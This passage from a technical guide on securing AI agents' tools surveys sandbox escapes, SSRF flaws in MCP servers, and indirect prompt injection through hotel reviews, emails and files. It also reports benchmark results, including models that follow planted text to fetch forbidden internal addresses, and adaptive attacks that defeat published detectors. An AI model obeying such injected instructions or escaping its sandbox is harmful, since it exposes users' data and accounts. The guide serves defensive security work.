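The check on attributes is still a blocklist. Filters have to read attributes like `x.city`, so the developers could not ban attributes altogether. The other checks greatly limit what an attacker can do with an attribute the list misses, but an allowlist of the collection's own fields would be stricter. It would also follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, since a forgotten entry would only block a legitimate filter. For a plain search by city, the simplest design avoids `eval`. Ordinary code can treat the argument as data and compare it with each hotel's city, which leaves no generated code to validate.

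In CVE-2026-25592, a mistaken label gave the model access to a helper that copied files from a cloud sandbox to the host. Code inside the sandbox had its own file system and could not access the host. But the model could use one tool to create a file in the sandbox and then use the helper to copy it anywhere on the host. Microsoft chose the folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in, so the file ran at the next sign-in.

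Files could also leak from the host into the sandbox. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any host path, so an attacker could use an injected prompt to copy login keys to where generated code could read them.

Removing the label was the more important half of the repair, because the model can no longer request the download helper. The added path check protects developers who call the helper from their own code. It converts the path to its full form before comparing it with a list of permitted directories, because a path can begin with a permitted directory and still lead outside it. Uploads got a similar check, but developers have to turn it on. A team can also guard against the original mistake by having its build fail whenever the registered tools differ from an approved list.

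### Choosing a control

Developers can limit the operations a model can request through a tool, or they can allow almost any request and confine its effects. Most systems need some of both.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposing the tool | Every attack through that tool | The feature |
| Typed and allowlisted arguments | Values outside the permitted set | Legitimate requests that nobody foresaw |
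| Parameterized queries | Values that act as commands | The model's freedom to write its own queries |
| Restricted interpreter | Some dangerous operations in generated code | Language features, and constant upkeep |
| Container | Access to the host's files and processes | Start-up time and careful configuration |
| Micro virtual machine | The same, plus most attacks on the host's operating system | More memory, and hardware that supports virtualization |
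| The user's browser | Generated code running on the server | A slow first load and fewer libraries |

The strongest control is not exposing a tool to the model, but people expose tools by accident, as Semantic Kernel's developers did. Withdrawing a tool can also repair a vulnerability: three of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined removed the dangerous feature.

Typed arguments give more protection when the type is narrow. A schema that asks for "a string" accepts almost any attack that can be written as text. All 1,856 MCP tools that Shi and colleagues inspected had a schema, so the presence of one can't be used to tell safe tools from unsafe ones. A useful schema limits a number to a range, a code to a fixed pattern, or a choice to a short list. An allowlist is easiest to maintain when the application already has the full set of legitimate values, such as the cities where it sells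 rooms. Even a perfect schema cannot establish that the caller is entitled to the booking or record requested.

The standard defense against SQL injection is to use parameterized queries, which send the command and the values separately. This works completely when the model supplies only values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, point out that it is not enough when the model writes the query itself, because the attacker can then influence the command. They recommend giving such a system a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a parser that rejects destructive operations. These limits prevent deletion, but a query can still return every customer's records if the account has access to them. If users ask only a dozen kinds of question, a dozen fixed queries are safer than letting the model write any query.

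Operating-system commands have an equivalent safeguard, which matters because command injection made up half of Shi and colleagues' cases. If a program passes a line of text to a shell, the shell can interpret punctuation in it as the start of another command. The program can instead give the operating system the name of the program to run and a separate list of arguments, without using a shell. This prevents the classic injection, but it still requires an allowlist of programs and options, because many ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs.

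#### When the application has to run generated code

Some applications, such as data analysis assistants, are of little use if they cannot run code that the model writes. A restricted interpreter is the easiest way to confine that code, because it runs inside the existing process and needs no extra infrastructure, but it also has the worst record. Besides the failures in LangChain and Semantic Kernel, Liu and colleagues broke the home-made sandbox in PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, although they credit its developers with good security awareness. An attacker had to get past both the framework's long prompt template and its limits on keywords and functions, but the resulting flaws still scored 9.8 for severity. The team also used a third-party library to bypass a restriction that LlamaIndex had added after an earlier report. Restrictions inside the interpreter are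 worth having as an extra obstacle, but the same process holds the application's memory and keys, so a single gap exposes both.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and other processes. It shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a kernel flaw or an unsafe setting can let code escape. Auto-GPT started a separate Docker container for each piece of code, which Liu and colleagues describe as a significant loss of efficiency. Other researchers had already found an escape (CVE-2023-37273) in one of Auto-GPT's setups, which left the container's configuration file writable from inside the container. Generated code could change the settings used the next time the container started and take over the host. Version 0.4.3 fixed this. Developers can tighten a container with Linux features such as seccomp, which limits the requests a process may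 make to the kernel, and setrlimit, which caps its use of memory and processor time.

A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down virtual computer with its own kernel. To escape, code that breaks that kernel must still find a second flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon's open-source Firecracker can start a micro virtual machine in a fraction of a second, so a provider can give each session a fresh one and discard it afterward. However, attackers seldom need to defeat the hypervisor if something else carries data across the boundary. Microsoft says an attacker using CVE-2026-25592 needed only a prompt, not a complex hypervisor exploit. A review of this kind of sandbox should therefore examine the file transfers, shared folders and credentials that connect it to the rest of the system.

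Several companies rent out sandboxes for generated code, including E2B, an early one that Liu and colleagues mention. Renting saves the work of running containers or virtual machines, but it adds a network delay to each call and sends the user's data to another company.

The last option is to run the code in the user's browser. Pyodide is a version of Python that runs in a web page, under the browser's own restrictions. Two of the 51 applications that Liu and colleagues tested used it, and the attacks on both failed because the server never ran the generated code. The page may have to download a Python interpreter before it can answer, and Pyodide supports fewer third-party packages than ordinary Python. The risk also moves to the user. Someone who attacks through their own prompt harms only their own session, but an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet could run code in the browser of the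 person who opened it. Code in Pyodide can normally access the page that loads it, so generated code should run on a separate web origin from the application's login session.

Most applications can reasonably start with a few specific tools that take narrow arguments and never run generated code. If the task needs generated code, a micro virtual machine or a well-configured container should run it, with no credentials inside and no network access beyond what the task requires. Most of the applications that Liu and colleagues tested kept their OpenAI keys in environment variables on the server, where any code that ran there could read them. A sandbox set up the same way would still expose the key to generated code, even though it protected the host.

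### Tools that fetch web addresses

A tool that only looks something up can also be dangerous. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server is often inside an organization's network and may be able to reach internal websites, administrative interfaces on its own machine, and the metadata service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Many of these services trust any request from inside.

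LangChain's `SitemapLoader` had this flaw in 2023. A sitemap is a file in which a website lists its pages, and the loader fetched every address in the file, without checking where it led, so that a model could use the text. Someone who supplied a sitemap could list pages on the company's intranet and might then read them in the application's answers. If an internal service performed actions on request, the loader could also trigger those. Palo Alto Networks reported the flaw, CVE-2023-46229, on October 13, 2023. LangChain fixed it in version 0.0.317 by adding an allowlist of domains. As with AutoJack, the model's resistance to injection was irrelevant, because the loader took the addresses directly from the file.

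The same mistake is still common in newer software. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that five organizations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found the flaws and said that five US federal servers still had unresolved findings.

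The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), a July 30 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the server cleaned user-supplied text but followed redirects without checking where they led. A redirect is a reply that tells the client to try another address. An attacker could therefore craft a path that started at the intended service and led the server to an internal one. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8.0. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and a defense against domain names that change their address between the check and the request.

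JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Mohiuddin rates the finding as medium severity and reports that JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code would all make the same mistake. The five cases fit his prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because he went looking for it. Shi and colleagues counted only three SSRF cases among their 53. The JPMorgan server illustrates how easily developers can introduce the flaw, since its developers used an allowlist for one tool but not for the second.

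General frameworks have the problem as well. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, September 2026) describes an SSRF flaw in version 1.0.0 of the AI toolkit for Laravel, a popular PHP framework for building websites. Two of the toolkit's adapters let a user's browser attach a file by giving its address, which the server fetched without checking. The flaw scored 5.3, and an update fixes it. The flaw had no CVE number when the fix came out, so a scanner that relies on those numbers could miss it.

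#### Why address checks fail

Checking the text of a web address is not enough, because the name in it can point to an internal machine. The name can also point to a public machine during the check and an internal one a moment later, which is called DNS rebinding. A harmless address can redirect to a harmful one. The same numerical address also has several valid spellings, which two pieces of software may interpret differently.

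Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain text, originally checked little more than that the address was not empty (CVE-2025-5276). Its maintainers then restricted it to ordinary web addresses outside private networks. Shi and colleagues report that this repair was insufficient because the new check had the same gaps as the project it came from. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, in `mcp-fetch-server`, with a severity score of 9.2. The flaw was in the functions `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, whose names suggest they were meant to prevent SSRF. It affects versions from 1.1.0 up to the fix in 1.2.0, and OffSeq knew of no attacks.

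A reliable check examines the IP address at the moment of connection, allows a connection only to that exact address, and runs again after every redirect. A network rule that keeps the tool's process off the internal network adds a second barrier, so a mistake in the check exposes much less. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* recommends combining destination checks with network segmentation, after reviewing SSRF flaws in an MCP server for Atlassian products and in Microsoft's MarkItDown. Internal services should also authenticate every caller, including programs on the same machine.

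#### Asking the model to do the checking

Some developers write the allowlist into the prompt and leave the model to enforce it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this in April 2026 with a concert information service they built. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any address it received, and the server had an administrative interface that only programs on the same machine could reach. They tried to make seven models open that interface, ten times for each kind of attack.

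With no allowlist, Llama 3.3 70B carried out every direct request, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Gemini 3 Pro refused some kinds of attack but complied in all ten trials when asked to call an address that changed stored data. An allowlist in the prompt stopped all the direct attacks. The researchers then planted a concert review that falsely said the allowlist had been expanded. Six models ignored it, but Llama fetched the forbidden address in all ten trials, up from six when its prompt had no allowlist.

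Ten trials in a single conversation are too few to rank the models, and several newer versions of the better ones have since been released. Still, every model used the same application, so the safety of its internal interface depended entirely on which model the developer chose. Many organizations pick a smaller or older model to save money, and in an application like this they would remove a security control without noticing.

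Shi and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for people who cannot change a server's code. Their system adds warnings about each tool's particular risks to its description and has the model review each call before making it. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks succeeded in 56.6% of trials without the defense. The warnings alone reduced this to 6.7%, and adding the review reduced it to 0.04%. Warnings about the wrong kind of flaw still reduced it to 9.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. The experiments used only malicious prompts, so they don't show how many legitimate calls a more cautious model would refuse. A team could reasonably use this method while waiting for a patch, but it would still need the patch because the method leaves the vulnerable code in place.

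### One tool, before and after

Suppose the travel assistant needs to read about a hotel that its search has found. A developer in a hurry might define the tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fetch_hotel_page",
  "description": "Fetch a hotel's web page and return its text",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["url"]
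  }
}
```

The model chooses the address, and the schema accepts any text. An instruction in one hotel's listing could send the tool to an internal service. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply an identifier instead, and that the application build the address:

```json
{
  "name": "get_hotel_details",
  "description": "Get details of one hotel from the current search results",
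  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hotel_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^H[0-9]{6}$" },
      "section": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["overview", "prices", "reviews"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["hotel_id", "section"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The function behind the tool repeats the checks, because it cannot assume that every caller has applied the schema:

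```python
import re
import httpx

HOTEL_ID = re.compile(r"H[0-9]{6}")
SECTIONS = {"overview", "prices", "reviews"}

def get_hotel_details(session, hotel_id, section):
    if not HOTEL_ID.fullmatch(hotel_id) or section not in SECTIONS:
        raise ValueError("Invalid hotel or section")
    if hotel_id not in session.search_results:
        raise ValueError("Search for this hotel first")

    response = httpx.get(
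        f"https://hotels.example.com/v1/{hotel_id}/{section}",
        follow_redirects=False,
        timeout=5,
    )
    response.raise_for_status()
    return response.text[:20_000]
```

The framework supplies `session` from the user's login, and the model never sees or writes it. The developer has fixed the destination, and the model's two values can contain only a letter, six digits and one of three words. A hotel must appear in the current search results, so an injected instruction cannot make the tool go through the whole catalog. If the booking service replies with a redirect, the function reports an error instead of following it. On the server, a firewall rule should let this process connect only to `hotels.example.com`, in case a later code change reintroduces the flaw.

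The assistant can no longer read a hotel's own website, which some customers might miss. If the product needs this ability, a separate process with no credentials and no route to the internal network should fetch the pages. Either way, hoteliers and guests wrote some of the returned text, and the model will read it before making its next call.

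## Handling what tools send back

The text that `get_hotel_details` returns can change what the travel assistant does next, even though the tool is now safe to call. Suppose a guest's review includes a note telling AI assistants to book a different hotel from the list. The model reads the note along with the prices and may write a booking call for that hotel. The call contains a valid identifier from the current search results, valid dates and the right customer, so it passes every check in the framework and books the hotel the reviewer chose.

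Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect attacks on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4, and showed that retrieved text could control whether and how the model called other APIs.

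They also described staged attacks, in which a short injection gets the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. A framework therefore has to treat every result as untrusted, including notes it stored after processing someone else's text.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals an attacker can have. The first is to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for, for example to send an email during a hotel search. The second is to make the agent call the tool the user did ask for, but with arguments the attacker chose, as in the hotel example. The second is harder to stop because the agent calls the expected tool at the expected time.

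### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Most of the studies below use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from four simulated workplaces. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one travel test, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in an email or a web page.

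| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark gives three scores:

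- Benign utility is the share of the user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

A security score means little without the other two, since an agent that refuses every request would have a perfect one. An attack can also fail to achieve the attacker's goal but still prevent the agent from completing the user's task, and only the second score measures this.

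In 2024, the most effective version of the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the agent reads, the rate was 92%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because less capable ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Recent models do much better. In the 2026 tests of three Claude models described earlier, only 0.09% of indirect injections succeeded without extra screening. Those tests used different scenarios, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress. Even AgentDojo scores are hard to compare across papers, because the benchmark has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals.

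Measured security can depend as much on the benchmark as on the defense. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to adjust its plans as it goes. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded in 1.9% of cases on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. The model's utility under attack was about 80% on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn.

### Making attacks less likely to work

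Three kinds of defense are meant to lower the attack success rate without changing the agent's design. They are probabilistic, meaning they can make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

The easiest defense is to mark untrusted text. The framework adds its own delimiters to those that vendors build in, and uses the system prompt to tell the model to ignore instructions inside them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result so that the model keeps following it. Developers can go further by training the model on many injections and rewarding it for ignoring them. A team that rents a model usually cannot do this itself, but it can choose a model whose developer has.

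A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads each tool result and blocks those that look like attacks. In 2024 a detector reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Agents read a lot of text, so even a rare false alarm adds up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results and a task involves reading 20 of them, it interrupts

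$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless tasks, assuming the errors are independent.

These defenses often look excellent on a benchmark's built-in attacks, which their developers could study in advance. A real attacker can study the defense.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested each of 12 published defenses against attacks designed to beat it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks all used the same general method, in which a program proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to success, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

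Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the 12 were meant only to stop users from extracting harmful content. These are results for defenses against prompt injection:

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | Above 95% |
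| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates for the first three had been about 1% or 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every scenario.

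Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages including plenty of computing power and, for some detectors, the detector's confidence score. Few real attackers would have all of these, so Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who does not know which defense is in use, gets a small number of attempts and sees only whether each one worked. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of this weaker attacker's adaptive attacks. Of the five defenses that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, also withstood the adaptive ones.

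Most of the models in both studies are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an attacker could do to a current one. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks will stay relevant longer. A team choosing a detector should ask how it performed against someone trying to beat that specific detector, and give less weight to scores based only on a public list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

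Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Attacks succeeded less often when the user named the action, even if the agent had to find the details in outside text. An application can therefore ask "Do you want me to pay this bill?" before it opens an invoice, so that the request to pay comes from the user.

### Deciding before reading

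Structural defenses limit what untrusted text can affect, whether or not it deceives the model. The simplest has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside data. If the user wants a summary of their email, the model selects the tool that reads email, and the framework withholds the one that sends it. This defense reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 7.5% in 2024. It does not help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. It is also unsuitable for tasks where the result from one tool determines which tool to use next.

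A fixed plan is stricter, because the model must write out the whole sequence of calls in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that 97 of the 144 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests need a tool call that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so a fixed plan alone generally stops them. The other 47 can work within the plan, for example by changing the account number in a payment the user requested.

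The plan may also need information from untrusted text, such as a date in an email. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. It stores its answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can use that name to have the framework display or send the answer without reading its contents.

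Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a set of later designs of this sort by 11 researchers, who accept that an agent built this way can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks. In the two-model design, an injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong value, and the privileged model will pass that value on without reading it.

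### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) closes much of this gap by tracking where each value came from. It adds an interpreter, labels and policies to the two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defense he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

The privileged model receives the user's request and plans the task by writing a short program in a restricted version of Python, in which each tool is a function. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. To extract information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model as a function and specifies the type of answer it must return, such as an email address or a date.

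The interpreter attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds: sources, which record where the value came from, and readers, which record who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then a document that combines $x$ and $y$ has the readers

$$R(x) \cap R(y),$$

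because only someone who may read both parts should read the whole.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call and returns a reason. Because the policy is ordinary code, an attacker cannot change its decision with injected instructions.

The planner has to write code that handles results it has never seen, so the tool descriptions must state the exact format of each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that this extra documentation was necessary for reasonable performance. A team has to write this documentation only once for each tool.

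### Sending a document to an address in an email

Suppose a customer tells the travel assistant, "Send the Lisbon itinerary to the address in Marta's last email." The planner sees only that sentence. Its program might look like this, adapting an example from Willison's account of CaMeL:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Marta")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the address for the itinerary",
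    email,
    output_type=EmailAddress,
)
itinerary = get_file("Lisbon itinerary")
send_email(to=address, attachment=itinerary)
```

The interpreter runs the first three steps without objection, because none of them sends anything to anyone. By the time it reaches `send_email`, the values have these labels:

| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | Marta's message | No | The customer and Marta |
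| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `email` | No | The customer and Marta |
| `itinerary` | The customer's own files | Yes | The customer and Marta |

The address is untrusted because it came from an untrusted email, even though it has the right format. A reasonable policy for `send_email` would be:

```python
def check_send(to, attachment):
    if to.value in attachment.readers:
        return "allow"  # this person may already read the file
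    if to.trusted and attachment.trusted:
        return "allow"  # no outsider influenced either choice
    return "ask"
```

The first rule protects confidentiality, and the second protects integrity, which here means freedom from outside influence. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, explains that when an action must satisfy at least one of these rules, data can go to someone new only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision. If the customer had typed Marta's new address into the request, the second rule would have allowed the message.

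If the email contains Marta's usual address, and the customer has already shared the itinerary with that address, the first rule allows the message without a warning. If Marta gives a new work address, neither rule applies, so the assistant stops and asks the customer, showing the address and the file name.

If an attacker has planted their own address in the email, the labels are the same as for Marta's new work address. The policy therefore triggers the same question, and the customer has to notice that the address is wrong. Labels record where a value came from but can't establish whether it is true. However, the attacker cannot add a step. If the email also asks for a scan of the customer's passport, that request has no effect, because the planner wrote the program before the email was opened.

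Under the first rule, if forty colleagues may read the itinerary, an injection could redirect it to any of them without triggering a question. This hardly matters for an itinerary, but a policy for payments should require a trusted recipient.

The program can often avoid the question by getting the address from a more reliable source. It could look Marta up in the customer's address book, or use the sender field of her message instead of the text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses with DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain it names. The policy could then treat the address as trusted. This would not help if someone had broken into Marta's account.

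### How well CaMeL performs

CaMeL's security results are very good and have held up when other researchers reran the tests. In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, two attacks counted as successes, and Garby and colleagues explain both. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, a case CaMeL's designers had ruled out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reran CaMeL on all 629 test cases and recorded no successful attacks.

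It is less clear how much useful work CaMeL can do. Tallam and Miller (2025) report a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, however, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tests with CaMeL's policies on and off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed about half as many tasks as with them off.

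Some of the difference between 67% and 30% may come from the setup. The rerun connected CaMeL's published code to the benchmark through an adapter, and the system is sensitive to details such as how each tool's description presents the tool's results. A team considering CaMeL should measure the completion rate on its own tasks.

### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer. A hotel's listing can still make the quarantined model rate the hotel the best in Lisbon, and the assistant will recommend it. Debenedetti and colleagues had anticipated this problem for isolated designs in general. Instructions in an email can also make a summary come out empty. Neither attack sends data to the wrong person, so no policy blocks it.

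It also does not suit tasks in which the user lets a document decide what the agent does. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task with the policies off, the planner wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent again. With the policies on, CaMeL blocks the attack. Garby and colleagues note that four separately built systems have had trouble with the same few cases, and suggest that these cases are the limit of what tracking data can achieve.

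CaMeL trusts the user's request as well, so if a user pastes in an attacker's text, the planner receives it. Tallam and Miller therefore recommend screening requests. They also warn that an organization with hundreds of APIs will have to write hundreds of policies and keep them consistent.

Information can leak through a program's behavior even when no secret value leaves directly. If a program sends a harmless message only when an account balance is high, the message reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL handles simple cases like this, but Garby and colleagues found that when a program skips a step because of a secret, the interpreter does not label the values the step would have changed, even though the lack of change is a clue to the secret. They also found that CaMeL's tracking does not cover the software that retries failed programs, so an attacker could in principle learn a secret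 one bit at a time by observing which attempts the policy blocked.

Each policy applies to a single call, so some rules that span several calls are hard to express. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the planner's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks rules like this on every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

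### FIDES and agents that plan as they go

CaMeL's planner commits to a program at the start. Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), designed by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose one step at a time and see some of the results. To allow this, FIDES labels the conversation, which starts out trusted. If the planner reads an untrusted result, the conversation becomes untrusted from then on, and the policy blocks any tool call with serious consequences.

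FIDES hides untrusted values to keep the conversation trusted for as long as possible. When a tool returns an email, the planner might receive the date but only a placeholder for the message text. Without reading the message, the planner can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a quarantined model summarize the text. The hidden text keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing an untrusted summary in the body.

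Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text says. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event for any meeting request in the last three emails, the next step depends on whether those emails contain one. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer this with only yes or no. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain instructions. A policy can therefore treat these answers more leniently than free text.

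Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They checked the successful attacks by hand and removed those the benchmark had misjudged. The percentages are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
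| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped the attacks, and they worked just as well on the ordinary agent, which does not hide untrusted values. Hiding those values let FIDES complete more tasks under the policies. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks the policies are meant to block. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and act on it, which the policy forbids.

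FIDES gives a weaker guarantee against indirect leaks than CaMeL does. It tracks the data that goes into each call but does not hide what someone could infer from the agent's choice of calls. It can also use more tokens, because the planner rereads the conversation at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token count, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times that count.

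Garby and colleagues have since recovered much of the lost usefulness. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that its label tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. A program in this language can declare a particular untrusted value trusted, and a reviewer can find every such declaration. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the program had declared the file trusted.

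A fixed plan with labels and policies is the strongest choice for an application with a few predictable tasks, and it is much easier to add at the start than later. An agent that has to react to what it finds will need something closer to FIDES, and it will probably refuse some legitimate requests.

### Data that moves between MCP servers

Labels are harder to maintain when an agent uses MCP servers from several organizations, because their results all arrive in the same context. Maloyan and Namiot, whose measurements appear above, propose an MCP extension called AttestMCP. Servers would hold certificates for the abilities they claim and authenticate each message, and the host would ask the user before passing data from one server to another. The certificates and message checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

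In those measurements, asking the user cut the success rate of cross-server attacks by 48%, while task completion fell from 94.2% to 87.4%. Telling the model in the system prompt never to move data between servers without the user's confirmation cut attack success by only 23%.

Maloyan and Namiot also report that AttestMCP reduced the overall success rate of their attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. That result includes an 8.7% success rate for cross-server attacks, which comes from blocking all flow between servers rather than asking the user. A single deployment is therefore unlikely to achieve both the 12.4% attack rate and the 87.4% completion rate. The experiments also assumed that users would review every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that people who see too many requests may click "Allow" out of habit.

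## Granting permissions and asking for approval

When the travel assistant cancels a booking, the booking service complies because the request carries a credential it accepts. The choice of credential determines how much damage a hijacked call can do and whose name appears in the log afterward. Developers have four main options:

| Whose authority | What a hijacked call can reach | What the service's log shows |
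|---|---|---|
| The user's | Whatever the token permits in that user's account | The user, even for actions the user never requested |
| The developer's | Whatever the developer's key permits, often including unrelated projects | The developer, whoever was using the agent |
| A shared service account | Every customer's records that the account can open | The account, but not the customer |
| The agent's own | Whatever its owner has granted to that agent | The agent, but not the person it was working for |

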